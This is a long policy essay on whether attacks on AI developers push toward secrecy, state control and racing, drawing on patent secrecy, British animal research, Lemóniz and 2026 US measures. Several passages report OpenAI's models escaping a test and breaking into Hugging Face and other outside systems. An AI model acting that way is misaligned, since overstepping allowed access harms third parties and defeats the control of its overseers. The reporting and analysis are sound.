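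The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* counts 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of September 2024. The government had imposed 356 of them in the previous twelve months, nearly three times as many as the year before. None of the 356 was a "John Doe" order, meaning one imposed on a private inventor. Over five years, private inventors received 76 of the 674 new orders. Only weaker sources cover the year to September 2025. One of them, a video about the system called *Your patent sucks*, gives 6,543 orders in effect and 18 new ones on private inventors.

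A developer can avoid the procedure by not applying for a patent, and AI companies already protect many of their most valuable methods as trade secrets. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, adds that since 2013 inventors have had more freedom to disclose their work before filing, so an order may arrive after the invention is already public. She also argues that orders on private inventors may violate the First Amendment because they forbid speech in advance. Few inventors have tested this in court. They may not know why the government chose their application, since the list of sensitive subjects is classified.

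An attack fits much better with a 2002 law on critical infrastructure, the systems that the country's security, economy or public health depends on. The law lets a company voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security information about threats to such systems, and it expressly mentions physical attacks. After a firebombing, for example, a data center's owner might hand over a study of the site's weak points. If the department accepts a submission as protected critical-infrastructure information, journalists and campaigners cannot get it through public-records requests, and a federal employee who leaks it can go to prison.

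That would keep the government's copy of the study secret, but it wouldn't stop the company from publishing its own information or outsiders from finding the same facts elsewhere. A company also can't avoid a separate legal duty to report something by submitting it under this program. The main danger to oversight is that a company might label too much as security information, for instance by including a data center's demand for water and power in a file about the center's vulnerabilities.

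Under these laws, therefore, the government could not classify a private company's research just because the company was attacked. The company would first have to take on government work, or Congress would have to change the law. An attack might make legislators more willing to consider a law against publishing research, but a firebombing at an executive's home gives them little reason to pass one, since the attacker didn't need the research.

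Officials would also have practical reasons to hesitate. A developer doing classified work needs secure buildings and background checks for its staff, which take months. It would probably have to move many of its foreign researchers to other work and end some collaborations abroad. A government that wants American companies to stay ahead of China would be reluctant to impose those delays.

### The secret review of AI models

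Official secrecy about AI nevertheless increased in 2026. On June 2, less than two months after the attack on Altman's home, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a weaker version of the order he had backed out of in May. The order told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorize compulsory licensing.

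Because the government produces these assessments, it can classify them without owning the models. A developer may not learn how its own model scored, since officials share the results only "as appropriate". Breaking Defense (2026) quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank: "You can decline the program. You can’t decline the label." The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that secrecy gives officials some freedom to widen or narrow their review without telling the public.

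The agencies finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline. But the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", according to Tucker (2026) in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the rules while most developers of open-source models had not.

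The reasons officials gave for all this don't suggest that the earlier attack on Altman's home caused it. The order cites the growing abilities of AI models, cyberattacks and the theft of American technology, and never mentions violence against developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. Leicht likewise attributes the government's growing control to the models' abilities and to accidents with them, such as the one in July when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The order can be explained without fear of violence, though such fear may have affected some officials privately.

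The government also became less open about its own safety research. Its small testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, stopped publishing its work, and by August members of Congress were asking why. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the center had lost staff, lacked a permanent director and was informally answering to a White House office. Any of these could explain the halt in publishing better than an attack on a company's chief executive.

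Developers are also tightening their own security, largely because of spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have recruited from American intelligence agencies to protect themselves against foreign governments. The threat of espionage gives developers good reason to hide their methods, whereas protection against firebombs requires guards and cameras.

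### How British animal research became secretive and then opened up

Animal research in Britain is probably the closest precedent for what AI developers might do on their own. During the militant campaign against animal laboratories, many universities and companies stopped discussing their work in public and declined to show journalists their animals. When Oxford University resumed construction of an animal laboratory in 2005, it kept the builder's name secret, and workers there covered their faces. From 2002, the government also let company directors at serious risk of violence keep their home addresses off the public register.

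This secrecy reduced what the public saw and heard from the laboratories, but not the state's access to them. Laboratories still needed licenses from the Home Office, whose inspectors continued to visit. Scientists also kept publishing their results in journals under their own names, and the government still published yearly statistics on animal experiments.

In October 2012 more than 40 organizations promised to be more open about animal research. In May 2014, 72 universities, companies, charities and other bodies signed the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research, organized by the advocacy group Understanding Animal Research. They promised to say clearly when, how and why they use animals, to improve what they tell the media and the public, to give people opportunities to learn about the research, and to report on their progress every year. Signatories began to publish how many animals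 they used, and some posted films from inside their laboratories. They did not have to reveal personal details that would put staff at risk. The number of signatories later passed 120.

Nobody has shown conclusively why the institutions changed course. Openness had become safer after the police arrested the campaign's main organizers in 2007 and attacks became rarer. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the first joint promise came five years after the arrests. A 2012 poll showing falling public support for animal experiments also worried research leaders. They had come to think that silence made the public suspicious and left their opponents, who sometimes had undercover footage, to describe their work.

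In 2006, while the campaign was still active, a teenager named Laurie Pycroft founded a group called Pro-Test to defend the Oxford laboratory. Hundreds of people marched through the city with it, including researchers who had reason to fear for their safety. Nobody was seriously harmed as a result, which made it easier for others to speak out.

British experience therefore supports the prediction that institutions under attack become more secretive, but not the fear that they will stay that way forever. Protection for individuals lasted much longer than the institutions' silence about their work. Since 2009, every company director in Britain has been able to keep their home address off the public register, even if they are not in danger.

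AI developers might do more damage than British laboratories by withdrawing from public view. The laboratories had to admit inspectors even if they refused to speak to newspapers, while American developers decide much of what outsiders can examine. University scientists also have to publish to advance in their careers, whereas researchers at frontier developers can become rich without publishing anything.

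### Disclosure since 2025

American states have meanwhile required developers to disclose more. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent danger.

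New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Starting January 1, 2027, it will require similar plans and allow only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois took a similar approach with SB 315.

California and New York adopted their laws before the attack on Altman's home, so the laws aren't evidence that legislators favor openness even after violence. Since then, opponents of disclosure could have cited the attack as a reason to repeal or weaken them, but the main pressure against state AI laws comes from the Trump administration, whose arguments about competition with China and a patchwork of state rules predate the attack.

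SB 53 gives companies a way to cite the risk of violence as a reason for secrecy. They may redact parts of a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer could reasonably say that naming the staff who handle emergencies would expose them to attack, but it could also stretch "public safety" to cover an embarrassing test result. The law makes abuse somewhat harder by requiring the company to describe what it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and to keep the full version for five years.

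No frontier developer is known to have cited physical threats as its reason for withholding research or safety information. Companies have cited commercial reasons, the danger of misuse and the risk of theft. Threats could have influenced a developer without its saying so, and outsiders would have no evidence of documents it decided not to write. Still, the LessWrong post of September 2025 predicted that companies would openly use security as an excuse to cancel audits, and no company is known to have done so since the April attack.

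OpenAI in fact gave outsiders more access. After its models attacked Hugging Face, it brought in two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to let evaluators from outside organizations work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Only five months after the attack on his home, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

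Those promises are hard to judge so far. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* referred to OpenAI's "new somewhat embedded evaluators", which suggests some doubt about how embedded they are. Evaluators would add little to oversight if they had desks at the company but could not see unreleased models, or if they could see everything but needed the company's permission to publish. A future attack could affect these arrangements more directly than it could affect a law, because a company can bar visitors overnight, citing safety.

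The record since April is thus weak evidence against the prediction that one attack would make developers withdraw safety information. Nobody was hurt, and later accidents with AI models created strong pressure for more openness, which might have hidden a small shift toward secrecy. The British campaign caused a general retreat only after years of threats against many institutions. Any secrecy that followed an attack could also change how rival developers behave.

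### What secrecy would mean for whistleblowers

Employees are often the only people who know that a developer has ignored a danger. SB 53 protects those whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. The largest developers must also let them report anonymously within the company. The new protections do not cover employees who go to a newspaper, or most of those in other jobs.

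Classification would take away much of this protection in practice. An engineer who found a dangerous flaw in a classified model could still approach an inspector general or the intelligence committees in Congress through approved channels. But she couldn't simply send the details to California's attorney general, whose staff may not be cleared to read them. Under Executive Order 13526, the government can punish contractors as well as employees for unauthorized disclosures, and leaking defense secrets can bring a long prison sentence under the Espionage Act.

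The order bars officials from classifying information to conceal violations of the law or prevent embarrassment, and it lets people with authorized access challenge a classification without retaliation. Since 1988 Congress has also barred agencies from spending money to enforce nondisclosure agreements that lack a statement preserving employees' rights to report wrongdoing. These safeguards help most when someone has broken the law. They would help less if a company legally trained a model that its own staff considered dangerous and an official sincerely believed that the details should remain secret.

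Most whistleblowers at AI developers face more ordinary risks, such as dismissal, that don't depend on a classified program. In 2024 former employees revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to agree never to criticize the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after a public outcry. In October 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #192* cited a Wall Street Journal story about OpenAI firing three safety researchers, though the reasons may not have involved whistleblowing.

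Tighter security could make speaking out more dangerous for employees. A company looking for spies watches for employees who copy documents or contact outsiders, and a whistleblower may do both. After an attack, managers might become suspicious of anyone who talks to AI safety campaigners, particularly if the suspected attacker had used one of the campaigners' forums. An employee who had only asked a friend at PauseAI for advice could then lose access to the systems she was worried about.

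Leicht argues that whistleblower protection becomes more important as the government and developers grow closer, and favors a larger role for outside evaluators for similar reasons. These evaluators could also help whistleblowers. If a developer let its embedded evaluators speak with staff in confidence, an engineer could show one of them a problem on her own screen without taking any documents out of the building.

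## State protection and takeover of developers

A government can protect a company from attack without controlling it. Arresting a man with a firebomb, for example, gives the police no say over what the company builds. But some opponents of violence expect attacks on AI developers to lead to absorption, in which the state controls a developer's work by giving the company binding orders, taking over some of its functions or owning it. Several steps lie between protection and absorption, and most of them require something that an attack alone doesn't provide.

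### From policing to ownership

In the United States, the main steps, from the least state control to the most, are as follows:

| Step | What it needs in law | Who pays | What the state controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | Existing criminal law | Taxpayers, through ordinary police budgets | Nothing inside the company |
| Critical-infrastructure status | A decision by the president or an agency | Mostly the company | Little, since most programs are voluntary |
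| State guards or insurance | Usually a new law | Taxpayers, or the company through fees | Some security standards |
| Procurement | A contract, and money from Congress | Taxpayers | Whatever the contract covers |
| Orders under the Defense Production Act | A finding that the order serves national defense | The government, as a customer | Which work comes first, and possibly more |
| Ownership | The owners' consent or an act of Congress | Taxpayers | Up to everything |

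Critical-infrastructure status gives companies advice, warnings about threats and a federal agency to call, but it doesn't give them guards. AI developers may not need a new designation to get this status, because the government already recognizes information technology as one of 16 critical sectors.

Government guards would be a bigger change. The law lists the people the Secret Service protects, and the heads of AI companies aren't among them. A state can guard private sites mostly at the operators' expense, as Britain does with a special armed police force for civil nuclear sites. The U.S. federal government already shares insurers' losses from terrorism under a law passed after September 11, 2001, but only if the Treasury certifies the attack and insured losses exceed $200 million. Losses from the alleged firebombing of Sam Altman's home were far below that threshold.

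The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it before other customers' orders. The president doesn't have to declare an emergency or point to an attack. In 2023, Joe Biden used the act's information-gathering power to require developers to report on their largest models. Donald Trump canceled that requirement in January 2025. Lawyers disagree about whether a president could also use the act to make a company change its product, for example by retraining a model to drop its safeguards.

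Taking over a company against its owners' will is much harder. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for what it takes, which for a leading AI developer would mean hundreds of billions of dollars. Buying a share by agreement is easier, and the government has done so without an attack to prompt it. In August 2025 it acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, using grants it had already promised the company.

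### A bank and an insurer for Huntingdon

The British government went well beyond policing to help Huntingdon Life Sciences, an animal-testing company that militants tried to close by scaring away its business partners. According to IR Impact's *That sinking feeling* (2001), the government was reluctant at first and acted after banks had withdrawn their services.

In July 2001 the Department of Trade and Industry let Huntingdon, an animal-testing company, use one of the department's accounts at the Bank of England. A Treasury minister told Parliament that Huntingdon was not a customer of the Bank (Hansard, 2001), although newspapers described the arrangement as a rescue by the Bank. Morris reported in *Bank of England agrees to bail out animal testing company* that the account would let Huntingdon handle more than £100 million a year in receipts and payments.

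The company's insurance broker, Marsh, pulled out after activists demonstrated outside its offices, and in December 2002 the department agreed to provide insurance too. Apart from terrorism cover, the government had never before insured a commercial company, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Huntingdon bail-out*. Soon afterwards Huntingdon lost its auditor, Deloitte, after a two-week protest campaign. Accountancy Age's *Deloitte severs ties with HLS* reported that the company considered asking the government to audit it as well, or to let it keep its next auditor's name secret.

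Patricia Hewitt, the trade secretary, explained the help in a written answer in Hansard (2002). She cited criminal intimidation of the company's employees and suppliers, and said commercial damage to companies like Huntingdon would seriously harm British medical research. Drug companies needed safety tests before they could sell new medicines, and Huntingdon was one of the few large firms that did them.

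Huntingdon repaid the department the full cost of both services, Hewitt said in Hansard (2003), though the department accepted that it might have to pay an insurance claim. The government got no board seat and no power over the company's research in return for its help. The campaign had made the state more committed to Huntingdon, as expected under the securitization argument, but had not brought the company under state control.

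### Airports and nuclear plants after September 11

The attacks of September 11, 2001, led the American government to take over one security function completely and leave a similar one in private hands.

Before the September 11 attacks, airlines were responsible for screening passengers. Most hired contractors, who paid low wages and had trouble keeping staff. On November 19, 2001, ten weeks after the attacks, President George W. Bush signed a law that created the Transportation Security Administration and gave it a year to put federal employees at the checkpoints. Passengers paid part of the cost through a fee of $2.50 per flight. Five airports kept private screeners under federal supervision as an experiment, and other airports can now apply to do the same.

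Even after the September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, legislators disagreed over whether airport screeners should be federal employees. The Senate voted unanimously for federal screeners, but the House first passed a bill that would have let the government keep using contractors. The final law was closer to the Senate's version. It left the airlines in private hands, although Congress had already given them $5 billion in cash and offered up to $10 billion in loan guarantees.

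Many people feared that terrorists would attack a nuclear power plant next. In November 2001 several senators proposed making the plants' guards federal employees too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, opposed the idea, and Congress did not adopt it. The commission instead ordered the owners to train guards better, limit their working hours and be able to repel a stronger attack. In 2005 Congress also required mock attacks at least every three years. The owners still hire and pay the guards.

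The hijackers had passed through airport checkpoints, so screening had visibly failed, even though the rules then allowed the small knives some of them carried. No one had attacked a nuclear plant, and the plants already had armed guards and a regulator with the power to demand more. Airport screening also had a regulator, which had struggled for years to get the airlines and their contractors to improve.

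Like the nuclear companies, frontier developers can afford good security, but no agency has comparable power over how they protect their buildings and models. If a deadly attack exposed poor security at a developer, Congress could create such an agency or have federal officers guard the company. Neither step would give the government control over the company's research unless Congress also provided for it.

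### How Spain took over a nuclear plant and then abandoned it

Killings at the Lemóniz nuclear plant in Spain led the state to step in, but the plant never opened, so attacks do not always entrench a project.

In 1972, the utility Iberduero began building two reactors at Lemóniz, on the Basque coast near Bilbao. The project provoked one of the largest protest movements in the region's recent history, most of it peaceful at first. *Controversia nuclear en España* (Fernández, Cuevas and Vergara, 2021) describes how the Basque separatist group ETA then entered the conflict. ETA's attacks on the site in 1978 and 1979 killed three workers.

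On January 29, 1981, ETA kidnapped the plant's chief engineer, José María Ryan, and demanded that Iberduero demolish the plant within a week. It killed him on February 6, hours after a large crowd marched through Bilbao for his release. The murder set off a general strike, the first Basques had held against ETA, according to the Auñamendi Encyclopedia, a Basque reference work. Iberduero suspended work on the plant, and ETA warned senior technicians not to resume it.

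The Basque government still wanted to open the plant, in exchange for a share of the profits and a larger role in energy policy. On May 5, 1982, the day new public companies for the project appointed their boards, ETA killed the project's director, Ángel Pascual. Arozamena Ayala's *Lemoniz Nuclear Power Plant* says the workers scattered and everything came to a stop. Iberduero's board formally suspended construction from May 13, according to a notice in Spain's official gazette, BOE (1982). The Christian Science Monitor's *Spanish nuclear power plant short-circuited by Basque terrorists* reported that the plant had by then cost about $1.5 billion and was practically finished.

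On August 27 the Spanish government issued an emergency decree putting the state in charge of the works (BOE, 1982). The decree set up a council to finish and start the first reactor. The government would choose the president and up to five other members, and the companies that owned and operated the plant would choose one each. The council could use everything connected with the plant as the company's own management could, and its expenses counted as construction costs. Iberduero remained the legal owner, and the decree expressly denied that the state was seizing the company or any part of it. Congress's standing committee approved the decree on September 21 (BOE, *Resolucion de 24 de septiembre de 1982, del Congreso de los Diputados*, 1982).

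The decree does not mention ETA. It refers only to "circumstances" that had left Iberduero unable to continue, and justifies the takeover by the country's need for electricity. This would hardly count as securitization under a theory based on officials declaring a threat, though it was among the clearest cases of absorption after an attack.

The council had the legal power to finish the reactor but could not make engineers feel safe. The Socialists won the national election in October 1982, and the new government of Felipe González did not restart the work. It included Lemóniz in a national moratorium on nuclear construction in 1984, and a 1994 law made the halt permanent. Electricity customers compensated the owners through a charge on their bills.

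Scholars disagree about how much of this ETA caused. Fernández and colleagues report that some give the group a leading role, while others credit the breadth of public opposition and think ETA only caused delay. The González government mainly argued that Spain no longer needed so much new generating capacity because the oil crisis had slowed the growth in demand. González later said he had based his decision on safety and radioactive waste. The moratorium also stopped two reactors at Valdecaballeros and a second one at Trillo (BOE 2019), though ETA had not waged a campaign against either plant. This makes it fairly likely that the second reactor at Lemóniz would have gone unfinished anyway.

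Even if ETA did not cause the moratorium, delaying the first reactor at Lemóniz may have mattered a great deal. Another Spanish plant, Almaraz, had begun operating in 1981, and the moratorium let several unfinished reactors go ahead. If ETA hadn't killed Ryan and Pascual, the first Lemóniz reactor might well have been running before González took office, and closing a working reactor would have been much harder than leaving an unfinished one idle.

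Several conditions made this outcome possible. ETA was an armed organization that had already killed many people, so the staff had good reason to believe its threats. The plant's facilities were attacked more than 300 times over the years. The work depended on specialists at one site that could not be moved. A large part of Basque society opposed the plant for its own reasons, and because electricity demand was falling, the government could give up the plant without risking blackouts. A new government could also abandon the project without admitting a mistake.

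ETA did not always succeed under similar conditions. It campaigned against a motorway in the Leizarán valley, and the authorities changed the route. But when it killed Inaxio Uria in 2008 because his company was helping to build a high-speed railway, construction continued. Some of the scholars whom Fernández and colleagues cite also believe that ETA absorbed an anti-nuclear movement that had begun peacefully, so the plant's opponents lost that movement even though the plant never opened.

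Few of these conditions apply to AI. A developer can move its staff to another office and keep copies of its models in several data centers. No armed organization like ETA has threatened its employees. The Spanish government also had no rival that would benefit if it gave up a reactor, while American officials worry that China will benefit if American companies slow down. Lemóniz shows that a government can abandon a project under attack, but doing so would be much harder for a government that believed it was in a race.

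### When the state steps in

In each case, the state intervened when a private company could no longer do something the state needed done. Huntingdon could not pay its bills without a bank, Iberduero could not keep its engineers, and airlines could not persuade passengers that their screening was safe. The number of deaths does not explain these responses by itself. Nobody had died in the campaign against Huntingdon when the British government became its banker, while the deaths on September 11 did not lead the US government to take over guarding nuclear plants.

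A more severe attack makes this kind of failure more likely and makes legislators more willing to spend money or create new powers. But the state has a reason to step in only if it depends on the company. Suppose attackers killed several employees of a developer, a third of the staff resigned and insurers refused to cover its buildings. The government could let customers go to a competitor if the developer made only a popular chatbot, but if the armed forces were using its models in a war, the government might guard its offices, insure it and order it to keep working.

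A state that can buy similar models from several developers depends much less on any one of them, even if it depends heavily on AI. It also has less reason to buy or run a troubled developer.

### Whether AI was becoming a security matter anyway

The most serious objection to the prediction about state takeover is that a government can grow more dependent on AI, and more eager to control the companies that build it, without any violence. If officials would have brought AI under security control anyway, an attack has little additional effect.

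Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of this kind in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay about the path to superintelligence. He expected the American government to be running some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could be trusted with technology this powerful or could protect it from Chinese spies. He thought the government would act once the models' abilities shocked officials, much as Covid-19 had. He suggested that, short of outright nationalization, developers might work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government. His account does not include attacks by domestic opponents.

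Anton Leicht disputed this sense of inevitability in a 2025 response to *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that great powers deter one another from building dangerous AI by threatening sabotage. Leicht saw little evidence that the United States was then treating AI as a military project. When Trump presented Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in computing power for OpenAI, he spoke almost entirely about civilian benefits. China's government also seemed to treat its AI companies more like carmakers than weapons manufacturers.

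Leicht gave commercial and political reasons why the government might continue to leave AI development in private hands. Private investors were paying for progress, so the government did not have to, and they might stop if a takeover made their returns uncertain. Competition among American companies was keeping the country ahead. Today's general models were also worth more to the economy than to the armed forces, he argued, because some errors that are tolerable in office work are not tolerable in military operations. A takeover would cost a lot of public money and would anger Trump's supporters in the technology industry, who wanted the government to leave them alone. Phones, computers and the internet had all become strategically important without the state taking charge of them.

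Leicht suspected that some people predicted securitization because they would benefit from it. Large developers could use close ties with the government to keep out new competitors, defense contractors could win long-lasting contracts, and AI safety advocates could present their concerns in terms that Republicans would accept. Others then adjusted their proposals to fit the predicted future, which helped bring it about. He thought this was a mistake because secrecy would weaken expert criticism and democratic control, security measures would be very hard to reverse, and a military race could lead developers to cut corners on safety.

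An attack on AI developers would affect the chance of a government takeover more if Leicht is right than if Aschenbrenner is. Aschenbrenner expects a takeover anyway, so an attack could do little more than bring it forward. Leicht thinks a takeover is less likely, which leaves more room for an attack to raise the chance. He allows that the national security interest could overcome the barriers he lists, "especially driven by some external shock". He does not mention violence against developers, but a sufficiently deadly attack would be such a shock.

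### What the government did in 2026

Events since then have partly supported both men. Officials became much more willing to call AI a security matter, as Aschenbrenner expected. But as of December 2026, the government had not taken over any frontier developer.

The harshest measure came before the April attacks and punished a developer rather than protecting one. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In February 2026 officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic comply, and to exclude the company as a risk to the military's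 supply chain. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that the Pentagon needed Claude and the second that using Claude was unsafe.

On March 3 the Pentagon barred Anthropic's products from its contracts under two separate laws. Its stated reason was that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and people could die as a result, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency.

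The courts split over the case. In August a federal judge in California rejected the Pentagon's use of one of the laws, which requires a risk from an adversary, and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law, two to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority decided that a supplier can be a risk without any hostile intent, and that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its advocacy. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported that Anthropic was contesting that ruling in November.

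If the ruling stands, the Pentagon will be able to put strong pressure on developers without owning them. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the Pentagon could use the law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions on its technology conflict with military needs. A developer that depended on defense work might give up a safeguard to avoid exclusion. The Pentagon gained this leverage through a contract dispute and made its decision more than a month before the alleged firebombing of Altman's home.

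The White House took a much gentler approach in the autumn. On September 29, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI). According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised to monitor their models with internal controls, create teams to do this, work with outside auditors and set up an independent oversight committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Its stated concern is the behavior of AI models, and it followed several incidents in which OpenAI's systems had escaped their limits and broken into outside computers.

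In December administration officials met the companies again and agreed that the companies would hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and aim for a first meeting of each board committee by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls should ensure, among other things, that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". They cover what developers' own systems may do to others, and would not stop an intruder from breaking into a developer.

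On October 4, shortly after Washington and Beijing agreed to hold talks on AI, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its stated purpose is to coordinate federal agencies so that America "continues to lead the World" in AI. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", particularly because of the country's adversaries, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported that he had said on television a few days earlier that "super intelligence is a national security issue".

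The country's chief intelligence official made something close to a textbook securitizing move by presenting AI as a strategic asset, naming rival states as the threat and rejecting a pause on those grounds. But the force has asked for little beyond what ordinary rules allow. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the force has 120 days to report on risks and recommend what the government should do under its existing powers. Clayton also argued that existing consumer protection and product liability laws could deal with harms from AI, and compared the government's task to promoting both aviation and air safety. The force's leaders include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, but also the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which mostly deals with competition and consumers.

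The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5. It is the only new body that an attack on a developer might plausibly have inspired, since it includes the FBI and aims to protect America's lead in AI from "compromise". But its founding memorandum is about the misuse of AI by foreign states, international criminal groups and people engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reported that Todd Blanche, the attorney general, similarly promised to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad". Prosecutors could stretch this to cover sabotage at a data center, which they already had the power to prosecute.

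Contract terms, rogue models, competition with China and misuse explain these measures well enough without violence against developers, which is not among the stated reasons. This is good evidence for the objection, at least on AI's status as a strategic asset. The measures also suggest that Leicht's barriers have held up better than Aschenbrenner's timetable would require. The administration relied on voluntary promises and existing law, and its most coercive act was to stop buying from a company. That could change quickly, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding, and Clayton's report may recommend further steps.

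Even if the objection is right that the government was going to increase its control that year anyway, an attack could still do harm by changing the form of that control. Clayton's force has yet to propose what the government should do, and a deadly attack just before its report could make it much easier to recommend guarded sites or background checks for staff.

### Who pays for protection now

Developers have so far dealt with physical threats mostly by relying on the police and spending their own money. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that five days after the alleged firebombing, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of its top executives was "going to be killed". He said he had come to warn someone, and the encounter ended without violence or an arrest. San Francisco police responded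 to several other threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. The article also found that executives at technology companies of all sizes were reconsidering their personal security and how they talked about their products.

The biggest companies can pay for protection that a government would otherwise have to provide. SpaceX paid Elon Musk's private security firm $4 million in 2025, according to AlterNet, a figure the company disclosed because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Meta spent more than $20 million on protecting Mark Zuckerberg and his family in 2024. These figures are a poor measure of how much the fear of anti-AI violence has added to security spending, because they predate the attacks of April 2026 and both men would need guards even if they had nothing to do with AI.

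For the same reason, these companies are unlikely to need the kind of help Huntingdon got. Investors are eager to fund them, and no major bank, insurer or auditor is known to have dropped a frontier developer because of threats. Smaller targets are more exposed. A local builder working on a data center, or a councilman who voted for one, like Ron Gibson, can't spend millions on guards, and an insurer could drop the builder without losing an important customer.

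Private security also lets a developer keep control of its buildings. Federal guards would probably come with federal access rules, which could exclude some foreign researchers and outside evaluators. A company that can afford its own guards therefore has good reason to refuse federal ones. It would have much less choice if its insurers withdrew after an attack or its staff refused to come to work. Either of these would be a better sign of coming state involvement than a further rise in security budgets.

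## Effects on the race to build advanced AI

The last predicted result of attacks is racing, in which developers or states sacrifice caution to reach a capability before their rivals. Faster progress alone is not racing, since a company that buys better chips may finish sooner without skipping safety tests. People who fear extinction from AI worry mainly about skipped tests, which make a disaster more likely even if nothing else changes.

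### Four ways an attack might lead to racing

Fear of attacks might make executives release AI sooner. *Rejecting violence as an AI safety strategy*, a LessWrong post from September 2025, predicts this but doesn't explain how an earlier release would protect anyone from an attack. Fear of the Basque separatist group ETA had the opposite effect at Spain's Lemóniz nuclear plant, where it drove the engineers away. Executives may react differently from engineers because they have guards and a larger stake in the company. But a developer that already uses every chip it can get can do little to speed up except cut safety work.

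Security officials might present AI as a contest with foreign rivals. Leicht argues that racing can get worse when competition shifts from commercial to military. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang explain why in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), using the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the Soviet Union was worse than risking nuclear war. Officials who felt the same way about losing an AI race might accept a 10 percent or higher chance that people would lose control of the technology. The scientists who built the first atomic bomb accepted far less risk. After Germany's defeat, they still feared that the first test might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of that at three in a million.

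These are good reasons to fear a military race, but they don't link such a race to attacks on developers. Officials didn't make that link either when they announced the charges over the alleged firebombing of Sam Altman's home. Jay Clayton later warned about not being first, but he was talking about foreign adversaries.

Cautious people might also lose influence. The LessWrong post predicts that politicians would cancel meetings with AI safety groups and that careful researchers would avoid the field. It also predicts that conflict would help leaders who like secrecy and quick decisions rise, and that employees would treat critics as enemies after an attack on a colleague. The post offers no evidence for these predictions. *You can't trust violence* complains that critics blamed the AI safety community after the attack on Altman's home. But OpenAI later asked two research groups from that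 community, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate its models' attack on Hugging Face. This is evidence against a general loss of influence, though campaigners may have lost access that technical researchers kept.

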